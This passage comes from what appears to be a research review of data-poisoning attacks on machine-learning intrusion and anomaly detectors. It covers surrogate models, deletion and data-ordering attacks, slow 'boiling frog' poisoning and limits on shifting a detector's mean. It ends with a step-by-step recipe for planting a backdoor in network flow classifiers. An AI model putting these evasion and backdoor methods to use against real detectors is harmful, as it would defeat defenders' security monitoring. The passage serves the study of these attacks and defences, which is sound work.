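An attacker with the labelled training data can train a surrogate without querying the defender's model. The attacker can then search for the decision boundary on the surrogate, which triggers no alarms and leaves no probes in the defender's data. However, the surrogate's boundary may differ from that of the defender's model.

In the one-feature example, normal records go up to 3.5 and malicious ones start at 6.5. Both learners considered so far put the threshold at 5, so either would be a perfect surrogate for the other in the first round. Suppose the defender worries more about missed attacks than false alarms, and uses a learner that puts the threshold a third of the way across the gap, at 4.5. The attacker still relies on a surrogate with its threshold at 5.

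| How the attacker chooses the position | Position | Label from the detector | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the surrogate's threshold | 4.8 | Malicious | 3.93 |
| Well short of the surrogate's threshold | 4.0 | Normal | 4.83 |
| With the detector's own labels | Just below 4.5 | Normal | 5.17 |

At 4.8 the attack backfires because the records fall on the malicious side of the detector's actual boundary. An attacker who leaves a margin for error avoids this but achieves only half the shift possible with the detector's own labels.

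Under self-labelling, the detector's answers are valuable mainly because they keep the attacker on the correct side of the boundary. The attacker could get most of this benefit by searching on the surrogate and sending only the final candidates to the detector, which takes one query per sample instead of three. Only the surrogate's mistakes would then set off alarms. An attacker who can't see any answers must either use Li and colleagues' method and accept the risk that the surrogate is wrong, or do without a model altogether.

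### Removing one piece of knowledge at a time

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured how much each gap in an attacker's knowledge weakens the attack. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The attacker may or may not know the first three, and leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. They point out that security companies tend to keep their features secret but not their algorithms, whereas research on black-box attacks mostly varies the algorithm.

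Their attack, StingRay, tries to get one chosen item misclassified without affecting the rest. To get a malicious app past a malware detector, the attacker takes benign apps that resemble it, copies a few of its features into them and releases them, expecting the defender to add them to the training set as benign. The attacker retrains a surrogate model after each addition and stops once the surrogate classifies the malicious app as benign. If the budget runs out first, the attacker abandons the attack.

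They ran 1,717 of these attacks on Drebin, a linear SVM that classifies Android apps using 545,333 yes-or-no features. Each attack could add at most 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set. The table gives percentages of all attacks. The last column also counts the attacks that failed on the surrogate but would have worked on the detector.

| What the attacker lacks | Succeeded on the surrogate | Launched and succeeded on the detector | Would have succeeded if all launched |
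|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The SVM's settings | 38 | 35 | 48 |
| The training algorithm | 42 | 33 | 42 |
| 90% of the training apps | 69 | 27 | 27 |
| 40% of the features | 77 | 12 | 13 |
| 80% of the features | 79 | 3 | 5 |

Not knowing the learner hurt the attack less than any other gap in knowledge listed in the table. With the wrong algorithm, the attack kept two thirds of its white-box success rate. Much of the loss came from misjudging which attacks to launch. When the attacker didn't know the SVM's settings, 48% of the attacks would have worked, almost as many as with full knowledge, but the attacker relied on the surrogate and called off more than a quarter of those.

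Missing features had the opposite effect and made the attacker far too confident. When the attacker knew a fifth of the features, 79% of the attacks succeeded on the surrogate but only 3% on the real detector. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising defence for a linear classifier. The attacker in Li and colleagues' paper knows all the features and training records but not the learner. On these figures, knowledge of the learner matters least, so the attacker should do well with a surrogate.

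That conclusion is limited because the "wrong" algorithm was another way of training a linear model, so the experiment doesn't show how a linear surrogate would do against a random forest. StingRay also depends less on its surrogate than a gradient attack would. In the malware tests, the attacker picked benign apps by their similarity to the target, and used the surrogate only to decide when to stop and whether to launch the attack. Choosing poison this way is close to a data-level attack, which probably explains why so much of it still worked when the settings were wrong.

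Not knowing the exact model reduced the attack's success even less on a neural network that classified CIFAR-10 images. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded on 70 of 100 targets. It succeeded on 65 when the attacker's surrogate had one layer fewer, and on 67 when the surrogate had half as many neurons in its fully connected layers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Even the fully informed attacker overestimated the attack's success, expecting 78 targets instead of 70, because the training software was not deterministic and the attacker's copy of the network therefore differed slightly from the defender's.

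The same two changes to the surrogate mattered much more for evasion. In a separate test on handwritten digits, an established evasion attack succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but 10% with the shallower surrogate and 20% with the narrower one. Evidence about how well evasion transfers between models may therefore be a poor predictor of how well poisoning does.

### Removing records with and without a model

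*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to comparing the two views directly. The attacker only deletes records from the training set, so that the retrained model gives one chosen test record a chosen wrong label. The attacker can delete at most √n of n records, or 20 out of 400.

The simplest method uses no model. The attacker takes the training records that don't have the wrong label and deletes the 20 nearest the target. Most of the records left around the target are then likely to have the wrong label. Another method retrains a model without each record in turn, deletes the record whose absence helps the attack most, and repeats. For 20 deletions from 400 records, this takes about 7,800 training runs. A genetic algorithm instead combines and alters sets of 20 records, keeping the sets that work best on the model.

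In a white-box attack, the search uses a model with the same configuration as the victim. A surrogate attack uses a similar model instead, such as a network with 8 neurons per layer rather than 16, or an SVM with a polynomial kernel rather than a linear one. The table gives success rates in percent for two-class problems. The first two columns of results are for the genetic algorithm, and the last is for deleting the nearest records. A dash marks a combination not among the main results.

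| Data and victim | White-box | Surrogate | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | 100 | 27 | 45 |
| MNIST, SVM | 82 | 15 | – |
| MNIST, naive Bayes | 100 | – | 80 |
| Synthetic points, neural network | 88 | – | 65 |
| Synthetic points, SVM | 87 | – | 48 |
| Synthetic points, decision tree | 85 | – | 90 |
| Synthetic points, naive Bayes | 58 | – | 17 |

Only the neural network on MNIST has all three results, and there the attacker did better with no model of the learner than with the wrong one. This is the best evidence here for ignoring the learner, but it isn't conclusive, since each rate comes from 50 trials and the 18-point gap is only about two standard errors. The surrogate's failure is still surprising, because the surrogate differed from the victim only in its number of neurons.

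The genetic algorithm may be the cause, because it tries many sets of records and keeps whichever ones change the surrogate's answer. With so few training images, some of those successes probably depend on quirks of that one model. Deleting the nearest records can't mislead the attacker in this way, though it also can't exploit such quirks.

Ignoring the learner still made the attack much weaker. The method without a model did 55 points worse than the white-box attack on the MNIST network and 20 to 41 points worse on four of the other victims. It did as well only on the decision tree, where its five-point lead is small enough to be due to chance.

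Barash and colleagues also present a theorem meant to show that deletion works against any learner that generalises well. It concerns a region around the target in which traffic with the wrong label for the target has probability above γ. The attacker removes traffic with the target's correct label from the region and replaces it with more of the other kind. If the learner's total error is then below some ε smaller than γ, the learner must give the wrong label to traffic in the region with probability at least γ − ε. But that label is correct for some of the traffic in the region, so a perfect classifier would also satisfy the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the target itself is misclassified, and the evidence for deletion comes from the experiments.

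Deletion also requires different access from injection, because an outsider who sends traffic to a network can't delete the defender's records. These results are therefore relevant to choosing records when the learner is unknown, but they don't show what Li and colleagues' attacker could achieve.

### Changing only the order of the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, describe an attacker who changes the order in which the learner sees the training records but not the records themselves. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, takes the training data in small batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. This works because a randomly chosen batch is, on average, representative of the whole training set, so the attacker reorders the data to make the batches unrepresentative.

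For example, suppose a model's only parameter is an estimate of the average of its training records. The estimate starts at 0.5, and training moves it halfway towards each record in turn. Two records are 0 and two are 1, so the true average is 0.5. The estimate ends at 0.78 if the records come in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, and at 0.22 if they come in the order 1, 1, 0, 0.

The general formula has the same feature. With learning rate η and batch losses L₁ to L_N, one pass through the data takes the parameters from θ₁ to approximately

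θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁).

When the attacker reorders the batches, the term in η stays the same, but the term in η² changes because it pairs each batch only with the batches before it.

The black-box attacker starts with no access to the model and no knowledge of the data, but controls part of the system that delivers the data, such as the disk or the sampling code. During the first pass, the attacker records every batch and trains a surrogate model on it. The attacker then ranks the records by their loss on the surrogate and delivers them in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest.

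On CIFAR-10, an attacker using a much smaller network as the surrogate lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% by rearranging whole batches. Regrouping individual images into new batches reduced the ResNet-18 to roughly random guessing. Its best accuracy under that attack, between 26% and 31%, came in the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting data. On a dataset of news articles, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect, while regrouping lowered accuracy by 2 to 34 points. Shumailov and colleagues report that the regrouping attack worked as well with the surrogate as with the real model. A crude surrogate is apparently enough when the attacker needs only a rough ranking of records.

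Planting a backdoor takes more precision, because the attacker looks for ordinary images whose combined gradient is close to the one that images with the trigger would produce, and gradients are specific to a model. With batches of 32, the more effective of two triggers produced the attacker's chosen label 91% of the time in the white-box version and 56% with a surrogate. With batches of 128, the rates were 69% and 68%. The headline comparison of 91% with 68% therefore mixes two batch sizes. These four rates also varied widely between target labels, with standard deviations of 13 to 21 points, so they give only a rough idea of how much using a surrogate weakens the attack.

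This attacker starts out knowing less than the one in Li and colleagues, an outsider who sends traffic, but can do far more because it controls the batches. The attack still depends on the learner, since it works only on models trained in sequence on small batches. Naive Bayes, for example, computes the same averages in any order, so reordering would not affect it.

### Whether to imitate the learner or ignore it

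Not knowing the learner weakens some attacks much more than others. Attacks with a surrogate kept at least two thirds of their white-box success in Suciu and colleagues' tests, but less than a third in Barash and colleagues'. Attacks that regrouped batches lost none. These attacks differ in how closely they fit the surrogate. The ones that used it for a rough ranking, or to decide when to stop, transferred well. The genetic algorithm, which searched for an exact combination of records, transferred badly even to a learner closely related to the surrogate.

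The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their data, their aims and what the attacker can do. Engstrom and colleagues' finely tuned poison images do not fit it, because they kept most of their effect under a different training routine. Their attack aimed to lower overall accuracy, and such an attack may transfer more easily than one on a single record.

Li and colleagues argued that an outsider can't use gradients without knowing which learner's formula to apply. An attacker with the training data can get around this by training several plausible learners, designing poison for one and testing it on all of them, without the defender noticing. If the poison harms every surrogate, it has a fair chance of harming the victim. Evidence from Suciu and colleagues suggests that an attacker in this position does considerably less harm by ignoring the learner.

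A set of surrogates helps only if at least one of them behaves like the victim. With self-labelled poison, a misplaced boundary can make the detector stricter. A method that uses only the training data, such as deleting the nearest records, does not depend on a guess about the learner. The 2018 attack lacks this advantage because it uses the detector's labels.

Li and colleagues took their two baselines, BASIC and RANDOM, from *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks against Black-Box Learning Models* (2017), which also assumes an unknown learner. They did not run that paper's own, stronger attack, presumably because it changes the labels of existing records, which their attacker can't do. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means they never compared their method with another serious attack designed for an unknown learner.

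### An experiment that would separate the two views

None of these studies compares all the relevant attackers on one task. Such a comparison would give five attackers the same training data, victims and budget, and vary only what else each one knows.

| Attacker | Knowledge beyond the training data | How the attacker chooses records |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The learner, its settings and the current model | Solves the bilevel problem for that learner |
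| Surrogate | A list of plausible learners | Solves the same problem for surrogates |
| Label-query | The current model's labels | Runs Li and colleagues' boundary search |
| Data-only | Nothing | Moves edge patterns outwards by a fixed distance |
| Control | Nothing | Copies random normal records |

The fixed distance could be the one Wang and colleagues used for their artificial outliers. The data-only attacker would then differ from the label-query attacker mainly in getting no answers from the detector. The control is BASIC from the 2018 paper.

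All five attackers should work under self-labelling, so that none gains from choosing labels. A second run in which every attacker chooses the labels would measure how much that choice helps. The victims should include the six classifiers from 2018 along with a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. Each surrogate attack should run once with a surrogate from the victim's own family and once with a surrogate from a different family, because most surrogates in existing studies are closely related to their victims.

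The poisoning budget should be set as a share of the final training set, perhaps 1%, 3% and 10%, which would remove the ambiguity in the 2018 poisoning ratio. Legitimate traffic should arrive between rounds. The experimenters should count every query and every alarm, and repeat the label-query attack with the probes left in the training data. They should report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, on traffic not used in training, and test every attacker on the same random data splits.

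If surrogates from the wrong family do as much damage as the boundary search, an attacker with the training data has little reason to ignore the learner. If they do less damage than the data-only attack, as happened with Barash and colleagues' neural network, the case for targeting the data becomes much stronger. The difference in damage between the label-query and data-only attacks would measure how much the 2018 method depends on the labels the detector returns.

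## How far slow poisoning can move a retrained model

An attacker has to get poison into the training set, however much they know about the learner. The defender decides which new records to accept and how long to keep them, and the attacker's records are mixed with other people's traffic. On a third view of poisoning, these limits affect the attacker's gain more than knowledge of the learner does. Most of the evidence comes from studies of anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag anything too far from it.

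### Boiling frog attacks

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between regional hubs. Their data came from Abilene, a network of 12 hubs, and recorded the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes. Traffic on many links rises and falls together, so four directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector subtracts the part of each new set of readings that lies along these four directions, and raises an alarm if the remainder, called the residual, is too large.

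The attacker controls one hub and wants to flood a victim elsewhere on the network with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without triggering an alarm. In the week before the attack, the attacker adds varying amounts of junk traffic, or chaff, along the route to the victim. If the chaff makes the route's traffic vary enough, the directions that the detector treats as normal shift towards the route, and the later flood leaves a smaller residual.

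For example, suppose that traffic varies independently in only two directions, and that the detector keeps one of them. The standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 8 in the other, which is the direction of the attacker's route. The variances are 100 and 64, so the detector keeps the first direction and sees a flood along the route in full. The attacker now adds chaff with a standard deviation of 5. If the timing is random, the variance along the route rises to 64 + 25 = 89, and the detector still keeps the same direction as before. If the chaff rises and falls with the traffic already there, the standard deviations add up and the variance becomes 13² = 169. The detector then treats the route's direction as normal, and the flood leaves no residual. (With four directions and 54 links, the change is a gradual rotation, not a sudden switch.)

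Timing also mattered on the Abilene data. One scheme randomly added either nothing or a fixed amount of chaff. Another raised the share of missed attacks further by adding chaff according to how far traffic at the attacker's hub was above its average. The unpoisoned detector missed 4% of attacks. Increasing traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 4% doubled that share, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. Using more principal components did not protect the detector.

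In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random. A locally informed attacker knows the current volume on the link where the chaff enters. A globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere. This attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the chaff that would hide the largest possible flood. Rubinstein and colleagues concede that such an attacker is unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the method. Small amounts of chaff compromised the detector in all three cases. But all three attackers know that the operator uses PCA, so the comparison measures how much an attacker gains from knowing the traffic, not from knowing the learner.

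The operator retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the detector flagged, so an attacker who adds a lot of chaff at once risks losing some of it. In a boiling frog attack, which uses the same idea as Li and colleagues' chronic poisoning, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, relying on each retrained model to tolerate slightly more than the last. Rubinstein and colleagues found that an increase of 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. If the growth compounds, the poisoned links carry about 16% more traffic by the third week than at the start. That is no longer a small amount, and the gradual growth mainly makes each week look much like the one before. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a moderately longer attack needs significantly less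 chaff.

The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median, which extreme readings affect less. The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If chaff raises the last reading to 40, the variance jumps to about 150, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which this deviation is largest. It also sets its alarm threshold with a Laplace distribution, because the residuals had longer tails than the bell curve used in the original detector.

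With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector performed close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE let fewer attacks through, kept more of the poison out of the training data and protected nearly every route, and it performed almost as well as the original detector on clean traffic. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that ANTIDOTE had a much lower false-positive rate under poisoning. Both detectors received the same traffic, so the attacker's gain depended on the learner as well as on the amount of chaff. A median stops helping once an attacker controls more than half of the readings.

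### How far an attacker can move a mean

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* gives exact limits on how far poisoning can move the mean of a centroid detector, which flags any record more than a fixed radius from the mean of its training records. The detector starts with n clean training records. Let D be the distance, in radii, that the attacker has moved the mean towards a malicious record. The attacker places each poison record in the best position, which is one radius from the current mean, directly towards the malicious record.

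Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data and that every new record comes from the attacker. The first poison record moves the mean by 1/(n + 1) radii, the next by 1/(n + 2), and so on, because each record counts for less as the training set grows. After i poison records,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least

i = n(e^D − 1)

records, where e is the base of natural logarithms. With n = 1,000 and D = 2, that is about 6,390 records. The effort grows exponentially with the distance, which is good for the defender. But a detector that never forgets anything also adapts ever more slowly to natural drift.

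A detector with a fixed window holds n records and drops one for each that it adds. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it drops a copy of the current mean. Each poison record then moves the mean by 1/n radii, however many came before it, so

i = nD,

or 2,000 records for the same shift. The same result holds on average if the detector drops a record at random.

Dropping the oldest record is worse for the defender. The first 1,000 records to leave are honest ones, which lie around the original mean, so removing them pushes the current mean further in the attacker's direction. Kloft and Laskov say only that a similar analysis applies, but under their update rule the attacker needs only about 1,160 poison records to move the mean by two radii.

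Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector that keeps its training set varied by dropping the stored record nearest to each new one. They used 100 records and between 2 and 100 features. The mean again moved at a steady rate, and the rate rose with the number of features. With few features, the detector resisted poisoning about as well as one that keeps every record, but with many, its mean moved faster than in a detector that drops a copy of the mean.

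### What honest traffic changes

All these figures assume that the attacker sends every new record. Suppose instead that each new record comes from the attacker with probability v, and otherwise from honest traffic whose mean is still where the detector's mean started. For the detector that drops a copy of its mean, a poison record moves the mean forward by 1/n radii on average, while an honest one pulls it back by D/n. The expected change per record is

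[v − (1 − v)D]/n.

The expected shift D never exceeds v/(1 − v) radii, where v is the attacker's share of new traffic, because the expected further movement is zero at that point. With v = 5%, the limit is about 0.05 radii, even if the attack goes on forever. To reach an expected shift of two radii, the attacker would need to control two thirds of new traffic. These limits hold for a fully informed attacker, so a less informed one could not do better on average.

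The limit on how far the attack can move the mean is the number of injected records divided by the number of honest ones, the same ratio that bounds the extra error of an exact error minimiser. The limit does not depend on the memory length n, so a longer memory only slows the attack. In a detector that keeps every record, the pulls of the injected and honest records still balance at the same point, but the mean takes longer to reach it.

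The actual shift can exceed the expected one. With n = 1,000 and v = 5%, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, almost half of the expected shift, so an attacker who needs slightly more than 0.05 radii might sometimes succeed by chance. The variance shrinks as n grows, so a long memory helps here too.

The analysis also requires the honest traffic to stay the same and the detector to accept all of it. If the mean moves far enough for honest records to fall outside the radius, the detector discards them and the attacker's share of the accepted records rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector starts to reject more than a share α of honest records, the operator returns it to an earlier, safe state. Given honest traffic that is symmetric along the direction of the attack, the expected shift is then at most

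[v + α(1 − v)]/[(1 − v)(1 − α)].

With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so the safeguard costs the defender little in the strength of the bound. It does require the operator to know which alarms are false, which takes labels or a reliable estimate. (One inequality in the paper is the wrong way round: the attack fails when the required shift is larger than the limit, not smaller.)

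### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these limits on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute in Berlin, together with 69 attack requests from 20 known exploits. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

In one test, the attacker controlled all new traffic to a detector that held 250 requests and, as each new one arrived, dropped the stored request nearest to it. All 20 exploits eventually got through, after poison requests numbering 2% to 35% of the training set. The mean moved about half as fast as expected for the detector that drops a copy of its mean, partly because the attacker had to build real requests that only approximated the ideal poison.

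The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary of normal traffic. By the formula above, an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. Simulations closely matched these predictions. For the most distant exploit, predicted to need at least 15.2%, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the nearest, predicted to need at least 5.5%, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

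These distances are much shorter than the two radii in the earlier example, which affects how much memory matters. The table gives the average number of poison records an attacker needs when n is 1,000. The fixed window is the version that drops a copy of the mean.

| Attacker's share of new records | Memory | For a shift of 0.18 radii | For a shift of 2 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Keeps everything | 197 | 6,390 |
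| 100% | Fixed window | 180 | 2,000 |
| 20% | Keeps everything | About 780 | Out of reach |
| 20% | Fixed window | About 320 | Out of reach |
| 5% | Either | Out of reach | Out of reach |

When the attacker sends all the new traffic, the exponential protection of a long memory hardly helps over such a short distance. The attacker's share of the traffic matters far more. At 20%, the attack takes longer but still works, while at 5% it fails however long the attacker keeps trying. Five percent is a lot of traffic to generate on a busy public website, but it may be very little on a quiet internal server.

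The formulas apply only to detectors that use a mean. *Poisoning Attacks agains Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Bhargava and Clifton, 2019) aims to predict how vulnerable a detector is to an unseen attack. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* describes estimates of the minimum number of poison samples for three other detectors, including the one-class SVM, and compares them with the numbers needed for the anomalies in standard test datasets.

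### Classifiers that label their own training data

Self-labelling also restricts which poison can enter the training set as normal, but whether honest traffic limits the damage depends on the learner.

Take the nearest-mean classifier from the one-feature example, whose normal records average 2 and whose malicious records average 8. Suppose that honest traffic keeps arriving and that the attacker supplies a share v of the records labelled normal, always just below the current threshold T. In the long run, the mean of the normal class settles at

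μ = 2(1 − v) + vT, with T = (μ + 8)/2,

and solving for the threshold gives

T = (10 − 2v)/(2 − v).

If the attacker supplies 5% of the records labelled normal, the threshold moves from 5 to only 5.08, and at 20% it moves to 5.33. To reach 6.5, where the malicious records begin, the attacker has to supply two thirds of them. The chronic attack in the earlier example got past 6.5 because no honest traffic arrived between rounds, and by then 320 of the 420 records labelled normal were poison. Li and colleagues' experiments also added no fresh honest traffic, so this limit did not apply.

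The maximum-margin classifier has no such limit. Its boundary depends only on the closest records of the two classes, so honest records at 3.5 or below don't move it, however many there are. If the defender keeps all the data, the poison stays effective forever. With a fixed window, the poison would eventually drop out, and the attacker would have to keep sending more. Discarding old data can therefore help this defender, although it makes a mean-based detector easier to poison.

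Forgetting old records also lets an attacker push the maximum-margin classifier's threshold further. Suppose the lowest malicious record, at 6.5, leaves the window and the next lowest is at 7. The attacker can now push the threshold past 6.5. If another intruder then sends traffic at 6.5, the classifier labels it normal and trains on it.

Once the boundary of a self-labelling classifier reaches real malicious traffic, genuine attacks that the classifier misses push the boundary further in the poisoner's direction, even if they come from people who have nothing to do with the poisoner. Kloft and Laskov's limit cannot be applied to such a classifier from then on, because they assume that all traffic other than the attacker's keeps its original mean and therefore pulls the detector back.

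This weakens the third view as a general claim. A small share of the traffic strictly limits what even a fully informed attacker can do to a mean. But Koh and colleagues cost linear SVMs about 20 points of accuracy with 3% poison, and knowledge of the learner was central to how they chose it. (Their attacker also chose the labels, which self-labelling would prevent.)

### Industrial control systems

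*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tested slow poisoning on detectors for industrial plants. An attacker might, for example, report a low water level in a full tank so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings and reconstructs it. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the readings for long enough. The operator regularly retrains it only on data that caused no alarm.

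The attacker knows the detector completely but controls just one sensor. Before the real attack, the attacker sends false readings that gradually come to resemble it, each close enough to normal to avoid an alarm. The poisoned detector must also not raise false alarms on normal data, since these could reveal the attack.

Kravchik and colleagues compared two ways to choose the false readings. The back-gradient method, which earlier attacks on classifiers also used, computes how each reading will change the trained network. The interpolation method tries readings halfway between the last accepted ones and the planned attack. If those would cause an alarm, it tries a smaller step, and after a success it tries a larger one. It needs a copy of the detector to test each step, but it doesn't need gradients.

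On synthetic signals, the back-gradient method could usually get the detector to accept larger attacks than the simpler interpolation method could. Interpolation did better on seven attacks based on data from a water treatment testbed. Each attack was run at four detector settings, and interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 cases, compared with 20 for back-gradient. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that larger steps work better on real sensors, which are less closely related to one another than the synthetic signals are. An attacker with full knowledge of the learner may therefore gain little from a precise calculation when the detector will accept only small changes.

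Some attacks needed a lot of poison. In one synthetic test, interpolation took 106 samples, more than ten times the amount of data in the original training set. Kravchik and colleagues point out that during such a long attack, natural drift may undo the poison and a human operator is more likely to notice the attack. They retrained on the poison and the last part of the old training data, so the tests don't show how a steady supply of new, unpoisoned readings would affect the attack.

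Recorded data also leave out the plant's response. In a simulated chemical plant, controllers reacted to the false readings by opening and closing valves, which changed other sensors' readings and could shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. Kravchik and colleagues trained one model to predict how the other sensors would react and another to predict shutdowns. Using these models, interpolation succeeded in all four planned attacks, after 4 to 11 poison samples. The detector raised no alarm in three of the attacks, and in the fourth it raised alarms only just before the shutdown, too late to be of use. The attacker needed a lot of knowledge, but much of it was about the plant rather than the detector.

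Knowledge of the learner still mattered when the attacker got it wrong. Kravchik and colleagues designed poison for the autoencoder and used it against a convolutional network. It failed to hide the attack in all 70 combinations of settings, although it reduced the size of the anomaly by a similar amount on both networks. Smaller differences did less harm to the attack. Back-gradient poison that worked on a detector trained by gradient descent also worked in 13 of 16 cases when the detector used a variant called momentum, and in 9 of 16 when it used another called Adam. (The paper gives these rates as 40% and 28%, apparently because it counts each of the 16 cases twice.)

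Lowering the detector's alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. Halving it caused many attacks to fail, and it could drop to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms on the water treatment data. Having the detector look at longer stretches of readings usually forced the attacker to use more poison, but slightly weakened detection. Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side, one that looked at 2 time steps and one that looked at 22, and rejected a sample if either raised an alarm. For the larger of two synthetic attacks, interpolation needed 8 poison samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against the pair.

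## Whether the injected samples would be accepted

Li and colleagues added their boundary samples directly to the training set as rows of numbers labelled normal. To poison a detector in use, an attacker would have to send real traffic with the right features, and the operator would have to collect it, keep it and label it normal.

### Who decides the label

Self-labelling gives boundary samples the label the attacker needs, because the attacker picks points that the current model classifies as normal. In the one-feature example, 20 records at 4.8 move the nearest-mean threshold from 5 to 5.23 and the maximum-margin threshold to 5.65. If an expert instead recognises the 20 records as part of an attack and labels them malicious, the thresholds fall to 4.73 and 4.15, and the detector becomes stricter.

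But the records don't have to belong to an attack. Suppose the feature counts failed connection attempts per minute. A machine that keeps trying to reach a disused printer will fail often but do no harm, and an expert will correctly label its traffic normal. Researchers call poisoning with correct labels clean-label poisoning. It removes a restriction that self-labelling imposes, because an expert will also label harmless records at 10 as normal, although the current model would classify them as malicious. Twenty such records move the nearest-mean threshold to 5.67, further than any 20 boundary samples could in one round. An attacker who can produce harmless traffic that looks like an attack can therefore do better with correct labels than with self-labelling.

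Correct labels protect some learners. If some function in the learner's class labels all traffic correctly, both honest and injected, a learner that minimises error exactly and has enough data will find a function that is just as good on honest traffic. Clean-label poison can therefore work only if the learner minimises something else or the features cannot separate harmless traffic from malicious traffic. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, discuss the same kind of overlap in evasion attacks, where intruders closely imitate legitimate records. In that case, retraining on the existing features cannot restore the detector, so the defender has to find new features.

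Some operators label normal traffic without a model or an expert. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that an organisation can use the regular traffic of its own network as its benign samples and get malicious ones from simulations or outside security feeds. Anything an attacker sends inside that network then counts as benign, whatever its features. This gives the attacker the control over labels that Li and colleagues thought outsiders would lack, but only for the normal class.

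An attacker can also use up the experts' limited time. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that even when an expert correctly identifies a poisoned record, the defender has already spent part of the labeling budget on it. Many defenders use active learning, requesting labels only for the records that seem most useful. These are often records near the decision boundary, so samples injected there would take up the expert's time. If the expert can label 100 records a day and the attacker sends 1,000, most will have to wait or be labeled by the model instead.

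### Whether the traffic can exist

Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish attacks in feature space, which change the numbers a model receives, from attacks in problem space, which change the traffic itself. A researcher can lengthen a connection in feature space by editing one number, but an attacker in problem space has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses between packets, and the pauses may change other features too.

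Li and colleagues' boundary search works in feature space and can change every feature at once. Suppose a record's features are 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500 bytes per packet. An outward step might give 10.4 packets, 5,900 bytes and an average of 450. No connection has 10.4 packets, and 5,900 bytes in 10 packets average 590, not 450. The nearest traffic the attacker can send may therefore lie well short of the boundary, or beyond it. The attacker could restrict the search to possible connections, but it would then have fewer directions to move in.

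Apruzzese and colleagues call the 2018 attack "unrealistic", mainly because its attacker knows all the features and can read and add to the training data. They describe the attacker as having no access to the detector's answers, but the 2018 pseudocode requires a label from the target model at every step. An outsider who cannot infer those answers from blocked connections might have to buy the same commercial detector and experiment on it.

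They accept that an intruder with a foothold in the network might influence periodic retraining by generating traffic. But they consider this unworkable without read access to the training data, because the intruder could not check that the samples went in. This seems too strong. An attacker can act without being certain, and ordinary traffic costs little to send. Their objection is more convincing for the chronic attack, whose later rounds depend on the success of the earlier ones. It is also convincing for commercial detectors that the vendor trains on its own data, because traffic on a customer's network may never reach the training set. (Anyone who did compromise the vendor could poison the detectors of all its customers.)

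An attacker may be able to evade a detector without poisoning its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues regard one evasion study as very realistic because its attacker knows only some of the features and has no access to the training data or the detector's outputs. That attacker reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70% by altering packet contents.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, came closer to poisoning with real traffic. Their detectors summarise a machine's connections over 30 seconds in counts, totals, minimums and maximums. The attacker can add connections but cannot remove any, so the counts and totals can only rise. The attack plants a backdoor as follows:

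1. Choose the eight features that matter most to the classification.
2. Find values for these features that are high but still occur in malicious traffic.
3. Look for a recorded malicious example close to those values, and extract the run of connections that produced them.
4. Add these connections to benign traffic before the defender trains, so that the model associates them with the benign label.
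5. Add the same connections to malicious traffic later.

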